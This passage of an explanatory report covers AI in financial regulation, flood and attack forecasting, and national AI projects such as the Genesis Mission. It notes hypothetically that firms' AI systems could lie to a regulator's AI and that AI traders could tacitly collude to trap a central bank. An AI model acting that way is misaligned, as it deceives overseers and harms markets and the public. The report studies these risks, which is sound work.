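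The theory also allows for investors who change what they buy because they expect the regulator to act. A tax on selling makes them less willing to own assets they may have to sell in a hurry, but the resulting higher price makes them more willing. In practice, rescues often work more like a subsidy for holding an asset, which gives investors another reason to buy too much of it. Under the theory's assumptions, better prediction does not make this problem worse, because it helps the regulator target its interventions without making them larger on average.

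This is a useful answer to the Lucas critique, but it covers only some of the ways investors can respond. In the theory, each investor is too small to influence prices or the regulator. It does not cover a large bank that studies the regulator's model and arranges its holdings to provoke a rescue. Coppola says the approach needs much more research before central banks rely on it.

### Two banks that can run or stay

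Banks and funds use AI too, and Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that it could either calm a crisis or make it much worse. In their account, financial firms try to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and mainly want to survive on the remaining day. A firm hit by a shock can *stay*, by holding its assets or even buying more while they are cheap, or *run*, by selling quickly, calling in loans and cutting off credit to others.

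The best choice depends on what other firms do, because the first to sell gets the best price. The table below shows invented payoffs for two banks, with bank A's payoff first in each cell and bank B's second.

| | B stays | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 100, 100 | 30, 80 |
| **A runs** | 80, 30 | 60, 60 |

If each bank expects the other to stay, both stay and get 100. If each expects the other to run, both run and get 60, though nothing else about their situation is different. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will stay. A does better by staying when

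100p + 30(1 − p) > 80p + 60(1 − p),

which means p has to be above 60%.

If a shock lowers the value of staying together from 100 to 85, both banks are still better off if they both stay, but A now needs to be at least 86% sure that B will stay. If the shock lowers the value below 80, A should run whatever it expects B to do.

AI could speed up this game, so that a run that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. It can also learn from how other firms' systems trade. Many banks may buy their analysis from the same few suppliers, which makes it easier for each to guess what the others will do. In the example, p would then often be close to 0% or 100%, and the banks would together ride out most small shocks and run from large ones. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make markets calmer most of the time but the worst crashes more extreme.

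People might also have less time to stop a run. In 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic, but an AI system might sell a bank's assets before its owner could answer a call from the head of the US Federal Reserve.

AI has not yet caused a major financial crisis, so much of this section relies on theory and on the record of older trading programs, which contributed to the crash of October 1987 and to several brief "flash crashes" since. Simulations suggest that the risk depends on the type of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action earns the most. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated well but were prone to runs. Runs were less common with the language models, whose behaviour was harder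 to predict.

More data would not necessarily make crises predictable. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, so 14 years of data from one country would contain a third of a crisis on average, though Clayton and Coppola's data happen to include the 2008 crisis. Crises also differ in their details, and firms may not know themselves how they would react to the next one. AI may therefore be least reliable in a crisis, when the stakes are highest.

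Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to promise help under fixed rules that take effect automatically. Suppose the central bank in the example lends to any bank that keeps its assets, which raises the payoff for staying while the other bank runs from 30 to 70. Staying is now better whatever the other bank does. If the other stays, a bank gets 100 by staying and 80 by running, and if the other runs, it gets 70 by staying and 60 by running. Both banks therefore stay, and the central bank never has to lend. But if the rules are badly designed, firms could exploit them, much as the fund in the earlier example bought risky bonds because it expected a rescue.

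They also propose that regulators build their own AI and connect it directly to the AI of private firms. The regulator's AI could query every bank's system on how it would respond to a given shock, add up the responses, send the result back and repeat until the responses stopped changing. In a crisis, officials could test a rescue this way before trying it.

Of all the proposals for finance, this comes closest to Dubarle's governing machine. It also avoids part of Hayek's argument about local knowledge, because the regulator can ask how firms would act without collecting everything they know. But firms may lie. A bank would have good reason to have its AI predict disaster unless the bank gets help. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest asking many firms the same question in different ways. This would make lying harder, but firms could still do it, especially if they would all benefit from the same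 lie.

### Aladdin and the risk of shared models

Private companies already run risk systems on a very large scale. The best known is Aladdin, which belongs to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Aladdin tracks what a client owns, estimates how much those holdings would lose if, for example, interest rates rose, and processes the client's trades. BlackRock uses it for its own funds and sells it to insurers, pension funds and rival asset managers. In 2020 the Financial Times found that about a third of Aladdin's roughly 240 clients had $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform.

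Critics worry that investors who measure risk the same way will sell the same assets at the same time. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) make this argument about AI in general. If firms that share a model all decide to sell, nobody is left to buy, and prices fall further than the news justifies. These firms will also all overlook any danger that the model fails to detect.

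BlackRock has replied that Aladdin provides information, while clients choose their own assumptions and decide for themselves what to buy or sell. That is a good answer to the suggestion that BlackRock commands all the money on the platform, but a weaker one to the worry about uniform behaviour, since investors who see the same warning may react the same way without being told to. How often they do so depends on how different they are. A pension fund that will not need its money for thirty years can ignore a warning that would make a heavily indebted fund sell.

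Regulators may end up using the same models as the firms they watch. Danielsson thinks most of them lack the money and staff to match frontier models, so they will have to choose between running weaker open-weight models on their own machines and using the same suppliers as the banks. He names the Bank of Korea as an exception, because it runs its own platform on a Korean model. A regulator is supposed to notice what no single firm can see, which would be harder if its model had the same blind spots as the firms' models. It might even take agreement between its model and everyone else's as evidence that nothing is wrong.

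### Which systems act

The public systems in this field only advise, and most are still research. The systems that trade on their own belong to private firms.

| System | Who runs it | Acts or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton and Coppola's model | University researchers | Advises: it forecasts trades, and a regulator would decide what to do |
| SPOT | ECB researchers | Advises: it estimates the danger from possible triggers |
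| Aladdin | BlackRock | Advises on risk, and carries out trades that clients have decided on |
| Trading algorithms | Many banks and funds | Act: they buy and sell without a person approving each trade |
| AI that manages a bank's cash | Individual banks | Can act, if the bank lets it sell assets or withdraw credit |
| Automatic central bank lending | Central banks, if they adopt the proposal | Would act, under rules that people set beforehand |

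Many competing owners, like the hedge funds in Rees's forecast, have AI systems that act in the market, which is close to the opposite of one powerful state AI steering it. But if Danielsson and Uthemann are right about the speed of future crises, central banks will feel pressure to let their own systems act as well, because an official who had to read a report first would respond too late.

### Why the market may understand the central bank better

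Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that a central bank could keep up even with good AI of its own. He makes the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper written for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole in August 2026. He presents it as a speculative account of what could go wrong, but thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

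His main concept is *asymmetric understanding*, in which one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first side is systematically wrong. This differs from asymmetric information, which economists have long studied, in which one side knows something that the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know about a fault that the buyer doesn't, but both understand what a fault is, so the buyer can ask about it or demand a guarantee.

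Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Expert commentators thought the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped to win the game. They could see the whole board and knew all the rules, but they misjudged the move because AlphaGo evaluated positions differently. Once they worked out the reason for the move, the asymmetry disappeared.

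Central banks are unusually easy to study because they try to be predictable and publish speeches, minutes and forecasts. All this material is available for training AI. Being predictable helps central banks carry out policy, because if traders expect interest rates to rise next year, long-term rates go up today. Central banks also learn about the economy from market prices, and to interpret those prices they need some idea of why traders buy and sell. That becomes much harder if the traders are thousands of AI systems that respond to one another and whose reasons nobody can put into words.

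Traders could use this advantage to set traps. Suppose a central bank wants to raise interest rates to reduce inflation. It may decide not to if large investors have borrowed so much that higher rates would bankrupt them and cause a crisis. Brunnermeier worries that AI systems could deliberately create such a situation, and that officials would recognise it only afterwards, like the experts who were puzzled by AlphaGo's move.

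He therefore recommends simple, strict rules, because a finely tuned rule gives a cleverer opponent more details to exploit. Deliberate vagueness about when the central bank will step in would no longer help either, since AI could work out the pattern from past decisions. Only true randomness within announced limits would remain unpredictable.

The weakest step in this argument is the move from single traders to "the market". Lee Sedol faced one opponent with one goal, whereas traders compete with one another. If one fund sets a trap, another can bet against it. Brunnermeier himself notes that when two AI traders cannot read each other, neither has an advantage in understanding. For the market as a whole to outwit a central bank, the AI traders would have to work together, at least tacitly. Some simulations suggest that this can happen without communication, but other evidence is mixed. Much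 depends on whether traders use similar systems, so the number of suppliers again matters.

### Switching AI off

The obvious safeguard is a switch that stops AI trading. Exchanges already halt trading briefly when prices fall too fast, and Brunnermeier thinks these halts have worked well in flash crashes because they give people time to understand what is happening. But AI traders might learn to exploit the halts, for example by triggering one to shut out rivals.

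Switching AI off entirely could do more harm. Algorithms now do most of the routine buying and selling that lets others trade whenever they want. If they stopped suddenly, investors would struggle to sell anything, and those halfway through a series of trades meant to reduce their risk would be left exposed. Human traders could not replace the machines, whereas Waymo could halt its freeway rides because its passengers had other ways to travel. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that a kill switch would work in most cases, because it is hard to predict how the other systems would respond.

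As a remedy, Brunnermeier proposes running two separate markets, one for fast AI traders and one for slow, simple orders that people can handle. If the first failed, essential trading could move to the second. Dividing buyers and sellers between two markets would make ordinary trading less efficient, but it would also keep some people in practice. Brunnermeier considers this important because skills fade when nobody uses them. Satellite navigation, for instance, has made people worse at finding their way. When a power cut stopped card payments in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, people could pay only with cash, which works as a backup only as long as someone keeps supplying it.

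Dependence on AI is more dangerous when there are few suppliers. If many companies offer similar models, a bank can replace one that fails. If every bank uses the same model, a single fault affects them all at once, and the supplier can dictate its terms. A country whose banks rely on a foreign model might not even be able to enforce its own rules. Brunnermeier wants regulators to test whether banks could keep working if a widely used model failed or its owner suddenly withdrew it, by switching to a rival or an older version. He also wants rules that make switching easy. Open-weight models would help, since a bank could keep its own copy.

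### A stronger model for the supervisor

Under Brunnermeier's boldest proposal, supervisors would always have AI one generation ahead of the industry's. No company could release an AI model, or a financial product based on one, until the supervisor had a more capable model. The supervisor might then understand the traders' systems better than those systems understood the supervisor.

This would deliberately put the strongest AI in the hands of the state. A supervisor could build its own models, but on the earlier estimate each would cost at least $2.6 billion before salaries, or more than $5 billion a year with a new generation every six months. It would also need chips and researchers that the leading companies want for themselves. More realistically, it would get early access to the companies' unreleased models. That would be far cheaper, but the supervisor would depend on a few companies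 for the tool it uses to check their products, and those companies could study that tool too.

The rule would also help the largest developers. A company could not sell its best model until someone had built a better one for the supervisor. A leading company with a stronger model in reserve could easily meet that condition, but a small competitor would have to wait for others to build one. This conflicts with Brunnermeier's wish for many competing suppliers. The supervisor could also delay any release by not acquiring a better model, so someone would have to oversee the supervisor.

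Brunnermeier's rule, as worded, would not cover the systems he worries about most, because a hedge fund that trains a model for its own trading never releases it to the public. A supervisor in Washington or Frankfurt also could not easily stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a new model. If every country adopted the rule, each supervisor would need a model better than any on sale in its market, and most could get one only from an American or Chinese developer.

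## Early warning: AI forecasts of floods and armed attacks

Disaster warning is another job people often imagine for a super-brain, and AI already does part of it. Google forecasts river floods in about 150 countries. In Afghanistan, the US military used a system called Raven Sentry to estimate where insurgents would attack next. Both systems are specialised rather than general, so they help show whether early warning needs a giant central system.

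### Rivers without gauges

Forecasters usually fit a flood model to one river at a time, using years of measurements from a gauge in that river. But only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and poorer countries tend to have fewer public measurements. In *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), Nearing, Cohen and colleagues trained a single model on data from 5,680 gauges around the world and tested it on rivers left out of its training data. Nature published the work in 2024 as *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*.

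A basin is all the land that drains to one point on a river. For each basin, the model takes a year of daily weather, a seven-day weather forecast, and fixed facts such as the basin's size, height and soil. It does not need a measurement of how much water is in the river today.

The model is a *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), which reads the days in order and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. Each day, it updates each number c as follows:

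new c = f × old c + i × g.

Here g is new information from the day's weather, f is the share of the old memory to keep, and i is the share of the new information to add. Suppose one number in the memory has come to represent how wet the soil is, and its value is 1.0. After a storm, with f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and g = 0.8, it rises to 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3. The model might then predict that more of the next rain will run straight into the river.

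The model learns these rules by comparing its predictions with gauge readings. Because it uses the same weights for every basin, it has to learn how weather, soil and terrain affect rivers in general. This lets it make predictions for rivers without gauges.

### The test against a public system

Google's researchers divided the gauges into groups, trained the model on all but one group, and tested it on the remaining one, using only years that were not in its training data. They repeated this for every group. They compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a public system that simulates the physical movement of water. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs GloFAS for the European Union's emergency service. GloFAS had an advantage in the test because its engineers had already adjusted it to some of the same rivers.

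*Precision* is the share of warnings that turn out to be right, and *recall* is the share of floods that the system catches. The researchers combined them in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A system scores 0.33 if half of its warnings are right but it catches only a quarter of floods. A "five-year flood" is one so large that it happens only once in five years on average. For floods up to that size, Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates.

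Five extra days of warning could save many lives. Nearing and colleagues cite evidence that early warnings reduce flood deaths by up to 43%. But the scores were low in absolute terms. For five-year floods, Google's same-day average ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South West Pacific, while GloFAS's highest was 0.32, in Europe.

### A stricter test

*When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) checks how much Google's published results depended on the rules of the test. Google counted a prediction as correct if it was within two days of the flood. It also defined floods separately for the model and the real river, so a ten-year flood in the model's own history counted as a match for a ten-year flood at the gauge, even if the amounts of water differed.

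Li and colleagues required a match on both the day and the amount of water, and also included larger floods. All the figures in the table are for same-day estimates, which should be easier than forecasts.

| Size of flood | Floods missed, Google's rules | Warnings that were wrong, Google's rules | Floods missed, strict rules | Warnings that were wrong, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
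| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

The strict rules are probably too harsh. Under them, a flood predicted for Tuesday that comes on Wednesday counts as both a missed flood and a false alarm. Separate definitions of a flood can also be sensible. If a model always predicts 30% too little water, a forecaster can set the alarm 30% lower and still warn people in time.

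But that adjustment can mislead people, such as those deciding whether to evacuate a hospital, about how bad a flood will be. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, tested ECMWF's own AI river model on a flood in the Belgian village of Straimont in January 2024. The model gave a clear signal six days ahead. The river's peak was at least a 20-year flood when compared with the model's own history, but about a five-year flood when compared with the gauge's history.

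Even under Google's own rules, the model missed two thirds of ten-year floods. Li and colleagues found that it still did better than GloFAS, so it is an improvement where nothing better exists. But many countries have models fitted to their own rivers, and beating GloFAS does not show that Google's model beats those. In one encouraging case, reported by Nearing and Cohen (2026) in *The next chapter in flood resilience*, the Czech weather and water service found Google's forecasts comparable in quality to those of its local models.

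Google has since replaced the model. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) compares the new version with the old one in about 1,200 basins. Where the new model had learned from a river's own gauge, its forecasts six days ahead were as good as the old model's same-day estimates. On rivers without a gauge, where data are scarcest, the gain was only one day.

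This evaluation also doesn't address the point made by Li and colleagues, because it measures how well the model predicts a river's flow on all days, not how many floods it detects. Much of the improvement came from adding GraphCast, an AI weather model by Google DeepMind. GraphCast improved the forecasts' timing but also smoothed them, which could hide the extremes that matter most in a flood warning.

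### Who gets the warnings

By August 2026, Google's river forecasts covered areas where more than 2 billion people live, according to *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026). Anyone can see them up to seven days ahead, for free, on the Flood Hub website. Google also shows them in Search and Maps. It sends notifications only to phones that have the Google app, have location switched on, and are in a supported area where Google expects a flood, according to its *SOS Alerts FAQs*. Google requires more confidence to send a notification than to show a forecast on the website.

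Governments and aid organisations can request a direct data feed, mainly for non-commercial use. The charity GiveDirectly used it in 2025 to send cash to people in Kogi, Nigeria, before the water rose, so that they could leave or protect their belongings.

In March 2026, Google began forecasting flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead. Cities rarely have sensors for such floods, so Google used its general model Gemini to extract records of 2.6 million past floods from more than 5 million news reports. It then trained a small, specialised model on some of those records. This shows how a frontier model can help with early warning without making the forecasts itself.

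### If Google stopped

Flood Hub's website, data feed and phone notifications would stop if Google closed the service. Google has no general obligation to keep running a free service, and poor countries with no forecasts of their own would lose the most.

It could build on existing code and data, though. In June 2026 Google published the code for both versions of the model under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Caravan, a public dataset, provides river measurements for training. The 2023 model took about ten hours to train on a single chip, a tiny fraction of the computing a frontier model needs. The Czech service has also connected Google's code to Delft-FEWS, a forecasting program that many flood agencies use.

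Keeping a service running every day would be harder, since it would need staff, up-to-date weather data and a way to reach people. If Google also withdrew GraphCast, a country would need a substitute, and the best candidates come from public weather services.

### Europe's public weather model

ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that works for 35 countries. It began testing its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in October 2023, running it four times a day and publishing the forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). On 25 February 2025, AIFS joined ECMWF's regular service alongside its traditional model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS beats the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones. It also uses about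 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast.

AIFS learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes. *AIFS* (2024) describes three parts: one turns the current weather into a compact description, another moves that description forward in time, and a third turns it back into a weather map. The system then starts the next step from its own output. Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts. Forecasters can be more confident of heavy rain over a valley if 40 of the forecasts show it than if only five do.

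ECMWF publishes the forecasts and has released the model so that others can run it. Forecasters in Malawi use one of ECMWF's tools for running such models to run a Norwegian AI model and compare the results with their existing forecasts, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and water.

For river floods, ECMWF's AIFL model came close to Google's older model, with a median score of 0.64 against Google's 0.68 at 1,218 shared gauges, where 1 is perfect. It scored higher than Google's model at 43% of those gauges. But when forecasts had to get the exact day right, it caught none of the floods that happen once in 20 years or less often. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when the weather forecasts it used were poor. Across all its test rivers, its median score fell from 0.66 with weather forecasts for one day ahead to 0.22 with forecasts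 for ten days ahead.

### Does early warning need a giant model?

Forecasting floods and weather does not seem to require the most powerful AI. A model that fits on one chip can forecast rivers around the world, and a weather service can run an AI forecast without owning one of the largest computers. More computing power also wouldn't solve the main problems in flood forecasting: most rivers have no gauge, and very large floods are rare. In Google's data, only about 260 of 5,065 basins had ever recorded a 100-year flood.

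Early warning depends on data from a few large public institutions. AIFS still needs ECMWF's physics-based system to combine observations into a picture of the current weather. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan note in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that most AI weather models depend on ECMWF both for this picture and for the record of past weather they learn from. Google's flood model also uses ECMWF's forecasts, along with rainfall data from the American agencies NASA and NOAA. Forecasting is therefore centralised around a shared public supply of data rather than one powerful AI. If those institutions stopped sharing their data, both private and public forecasts would get worse.

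### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry was much closer to the popular image of a secret state system. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who had worked on the intelligence staff of the NATO mission in Afghanistan, described it in 2024 in Parameters, the journal of the US Army War College. A small group of intelligence officers began developing it with private companies in 2019. Troops were leaving, so the officers expected to have fewer informants and less surveillance.

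The system used public and commercial data, including news reports, social media posts, satellite images, weather data and records of past attacks. It looked for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks. Attacks were more likely, for example, when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon was less than 30% lit and it was not raining. Some patterns went back to the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when fighters attacked the same places at the same time of year.

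By October 2020, Raven Sentry had reached a reported accuracy of 70%, meaning that when it gave an attack its highest probability, 80–90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time. Those probabilities were therefore somewhat too high, but Spahr considered the system about as good as human analysts and much faster. Analysts compared its warnings with other intelligence, and commanders decided what to do.

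The project ended when American forces left Afghanistan in August 2021. The US military has not publicly named a direct successor, though its Maven targeting system also uses AI to combine many kinds of intelligence.

### Why most alarms can be false

A system can be good at spotting attacks and still be wrong in most of its alarms, if attacks are rare. Suppose attacks occur on 1% of days. A system catches 90% of them, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other days. Over 10,000 days, this gives:

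| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **No attack** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. Yet the system is correct on 9,495 of the 10,000 days, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A system that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but would give no warning. The problem is worse for warnings of financial crises, because crises are even rarer.

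Raven Sentry's 70% is the share of its alarms that were correct, so it should be compared with the 15%. How impressive it is depends on how common attacks were. Suppose the system also caught 90% of attacks. If attacks came on 1% of days, reaching 70% would have required limiting false alarms to about 0.4% of the days without attacks. That limit rises to almost 10% if attacks came on 20% of days. Afghanistan was very violent in 2020, so the second case may be closer to the truth. The 70% also doesn't measure how many attacks came without a warning.

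A system that warns of armed attacks is harder to check than a flood forecast. If a warning leads a commander to send more guards and the attackers then stay away, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Unlike a river, attackers can also learn what the system looks for and change their habits, or feed it false information, as Spahr expected future enemies to do.

### Acting on a warning automatically

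A warning that is right 15% of the time can be worth acting on. There are 6.5 alarms for every real attack or flood, so if each event does the same harm, acting is worthwhile on average when it prevents more than 6.5 times as much harm in a real event as the money and effort spent on one alarm. Moving valuables upstairs or sending an extra patrol may easily meet that condition. If GiveDirectly sends a poor family cash because of a flood warning and no flood comes, the family still has the extra money.

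Even good warning services often give false alarms. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) estimates that 44% of the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings were correct, and that the service caught 22% of floods. The 44% is probably too low, because the warnings were checked against newspaper reports, which miss some floods. People still benefit from such warnings, but they may stop listening if too many are false.

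If the system in the example automatically ordered a strike after every alarm, 85% of its strikes would respond to attacks that were never going to happen. Later successes could not make up for the deaths those strikes caused. The system's speed would make this worse, because nobody would have time to notice a mistake.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose an analyst with other sources also recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. Of the 585 alarms, the analyst would confirm 81 real ones and about 25 false ones, so about 77% of confirmed alarms would be right. However, 19 attacks would go unconfirmed instead of 10. If the analyst looks at the same data or trusts the computer, the second check adds little. The value of human review therefore depends on the information and time the reviewer has.

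### Who can issue, withhold or check a warning

| | Google's flood forecasts | ECMWF's AIFS | Raven Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue** | Google publishes forecasts and sends notifications, while public agencies issue official warnings | ECMWF publishes forecasts, and national weather services issue warnings | Military analysts warned commanders |
| **Withhold** | Google can withhold its own forecasts and notifications | ECMWF can withhold a forecast, and a national service can withhold a warning | The military could withhold everything |
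| **Check** | Anyone can compare published forecasts with a gauge, where there is one | Anyone can compare published forecasts with the weather | Only people with access to the system |

The WMO insists that national weather and water services must remain the official source of public warnings, and Flood Hub directs users to official sources. This makes it clear who is responsible and keeps people from getting a phone alert to leave while the government tells them to stay. But Flood Hub's independent forecasts are also useful when a government is slow or reluctant to warn people, because they make a coming flood harder to hide.

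Google also works with official alert agencies in over 100 countries to bring their alerts to its users, according to *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026). A government could therefore make excellent forecasts of its own and still rely on Google to get them to people, unless it kept up other channels such as radio, sirens and text messages.

The military had good reasons to keep Raven Sentry's warnings secret, since publishing them would have told insurgents where the Americans expected attacks. But because of that secrecy, outsiders could not check the 70% figure. Li and colleagues could challenge Google's much more favourable account of its model because Google had published its code and past predictions. Even so, many places Flood Hub covers have no gauge, so the forecasts there are hard to check.

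## National AI projects: the Genesis Mission and proposals for a single programme

Private companies own most AI chips and build the best models, so a government that wanted a super-brain of its own would have to build one or take charge of a company's. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national project to apply AI to science, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares it with the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, but the mission relies on companies for the most capable models. Some proposals go much further and would put all frontier development into a single programme.

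### What the Genesis Mission joins together

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), puts the Department of Energy in charge. The department has 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from nuclear weapons to batteries. It must connect their supercomputers, data and robotic laboratories with commercial cloud computing on one platform. An AI agent on this platform might propose a new alloy, test it in a simulation, send the best version to a robotic laboratory and use the laboratory's result to choose the next experiment.

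The government's main asset is data that companies don't have. AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of SLAC, a national laboratory in California whose X-ray laser can produce up to 40 terabytes a second. The Rubin Observatory, which SLAC helps to run, will collect about 30,000 terabytes in ten years. The laser at full speed would produce that much in under 13 minutes. Much of the government's data still needs cleaning and labelling before a model can learn from it.

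The mission can use the laboratories' own supercomputers, including two new systems at Oak Ridge in Tennessee called Discovery and Lux (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). But the hoped-for acceleration of scientific discovery also depends on the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

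The mission's legal basis is thin. The order rests on the president's general authority rather than a law passed for the purpose, and a later president could revoke it. The mission can spend only what Congress provides. Companies take part through agreements, and the order gives the department no power to seize their models or chips. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, wants Congress to write the mission into law.

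### Whose models it uses

In July 2026 the Energy Department presented the platform in a pre-recorded video at a summit in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a "Model Access Gateway", where a researcher picks a frontier model, gets a key and starts work without waiting for a purchase to go through. According to a list that Certrec reposted, the mission's early partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with the main chip makers and cloud companies.

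The department is also developing models with companies. The first, Genesis-Science-1, will be an open-weight model for scientific computing. Its developer, Arcee AI (2026), will find the compute and train the model, while the laboratories will supply data, set realistic tasks and judge the results. The model will work in a closed-off environment that records every step, so that other researchers can check the work. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

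The Department of Energy (2026) has invited universities and companies to contribute data and adapt the model to their own fields. Another American company, Reflection AI, will supply open-weight models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). These models may be very useful to scientists, but they are not meant to overtake the leading companies' models in general ability.

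ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal meaning. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) is therefore about projects such as a computer simulation of a fusion device, not superintelligence in the usual sense.

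### Money and progress

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department announced $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, largely at national laboratories. In July 2026 the department allocated $250 million to 278 teams, and in October it awarded another $159 million to 12 larger projects. The three amounts total $729 million, some of it spread over several years. OpenAI reportedly spent about 22 times as much on cloud computing in 2025 alone.

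Other contributions are larger. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) put the partners' commitments at just over $800 million. The $2.5 billion is close to the lowest estimate above for developing one frontier model, but hundreds of teams share it. Its value also depends on how the companies price their own services.

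Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. In late November 2026 Congress had still not agreed on a budget, and Gil said a lack of money was limiting the mission. He also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the office were doing so, any gains from AI would first have to make up for the research that lost funding.

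The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Its results so far are mainly partners, tools and projects (297, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*). It is too early to tell whether research has sped up.

Congress can check the mission through its budget, but the yearly progress report the order requires goes to the president. Outsiders will be able to test Genesis-Science-1 once they can download it, while the companies keep control of the closed models behind the gateway. Research teams typically own what they invent, and the government gets a right to use it. Genesis is therefore a central system in that a state runs the platform, but it does not steer an economy, and the state does not own the strongest AI on it.

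### China and Europe

The Chinese state directs its industry more firmly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes massive subsidies for chosen industries, including AI and robotics, and a growing role for state-owned firms. The commission isn't a neutral observer, since its job is to look for threats to American security, but China's own plans also show a strong state role. The State Council, China's cabinet, set a target in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 of more than 70% uptake for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The plan is for spreading AI through the economy, and China's best-known models come from competing companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

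Europe has concentrated on public supercomputers. JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. German public bodies and EuroHPC, a European partnership, paid for it, and researchers and companies apply for time on it. If each chip did as much work as an H100, the training run in the earlier example would occupy the whole machine for more than three years. The European Union has also proposed "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, with companies paying part of the cost. These would be large enough for serious model training but would still have less capacity than the leading American labs.

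### The call for a Manhattan Project

In 2024, a year before Genesis, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a more ambitious project. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The government would give long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that can require suppliers to fill government orders before others.

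The commission's 12 members approved the report unanimously, but the recommendation leaves its goal unclear. It defines AGI both as AI at least as good as people in every field of thought and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI with ordinary human ability might meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

The recommendation also doesn't clearly call for a single project. In the original Manhattan Project, companies such as DuPont built and ran plants, but the government owned the plants and the bombs. The commission's contracts could instead leave several companies competing, each with its own models. The commission didn't choose between central systems and robots either. AI News' *US eyes AGI breakthrough in escalating China tech rivalry* notes that its report also recommended restrictions on humanoid robots.

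### Seven safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, used interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to work out how to reduce the danger if the United States merged frontier AI development into one project under its direct control. The paper takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

| Feature | What it would do |
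|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get warnings quickly from technical staff to the project's leaders, and protect people who raise concerns |
| Pause protocols | Set limits at which work must stop, and let staff halt a training run |
| Board oversight | Give technically expert civilians binding authority over major decisions |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams check safety work and estimate the probability of disaster |
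| Geopolitics division | Follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as theft, attack or an internal power grab |
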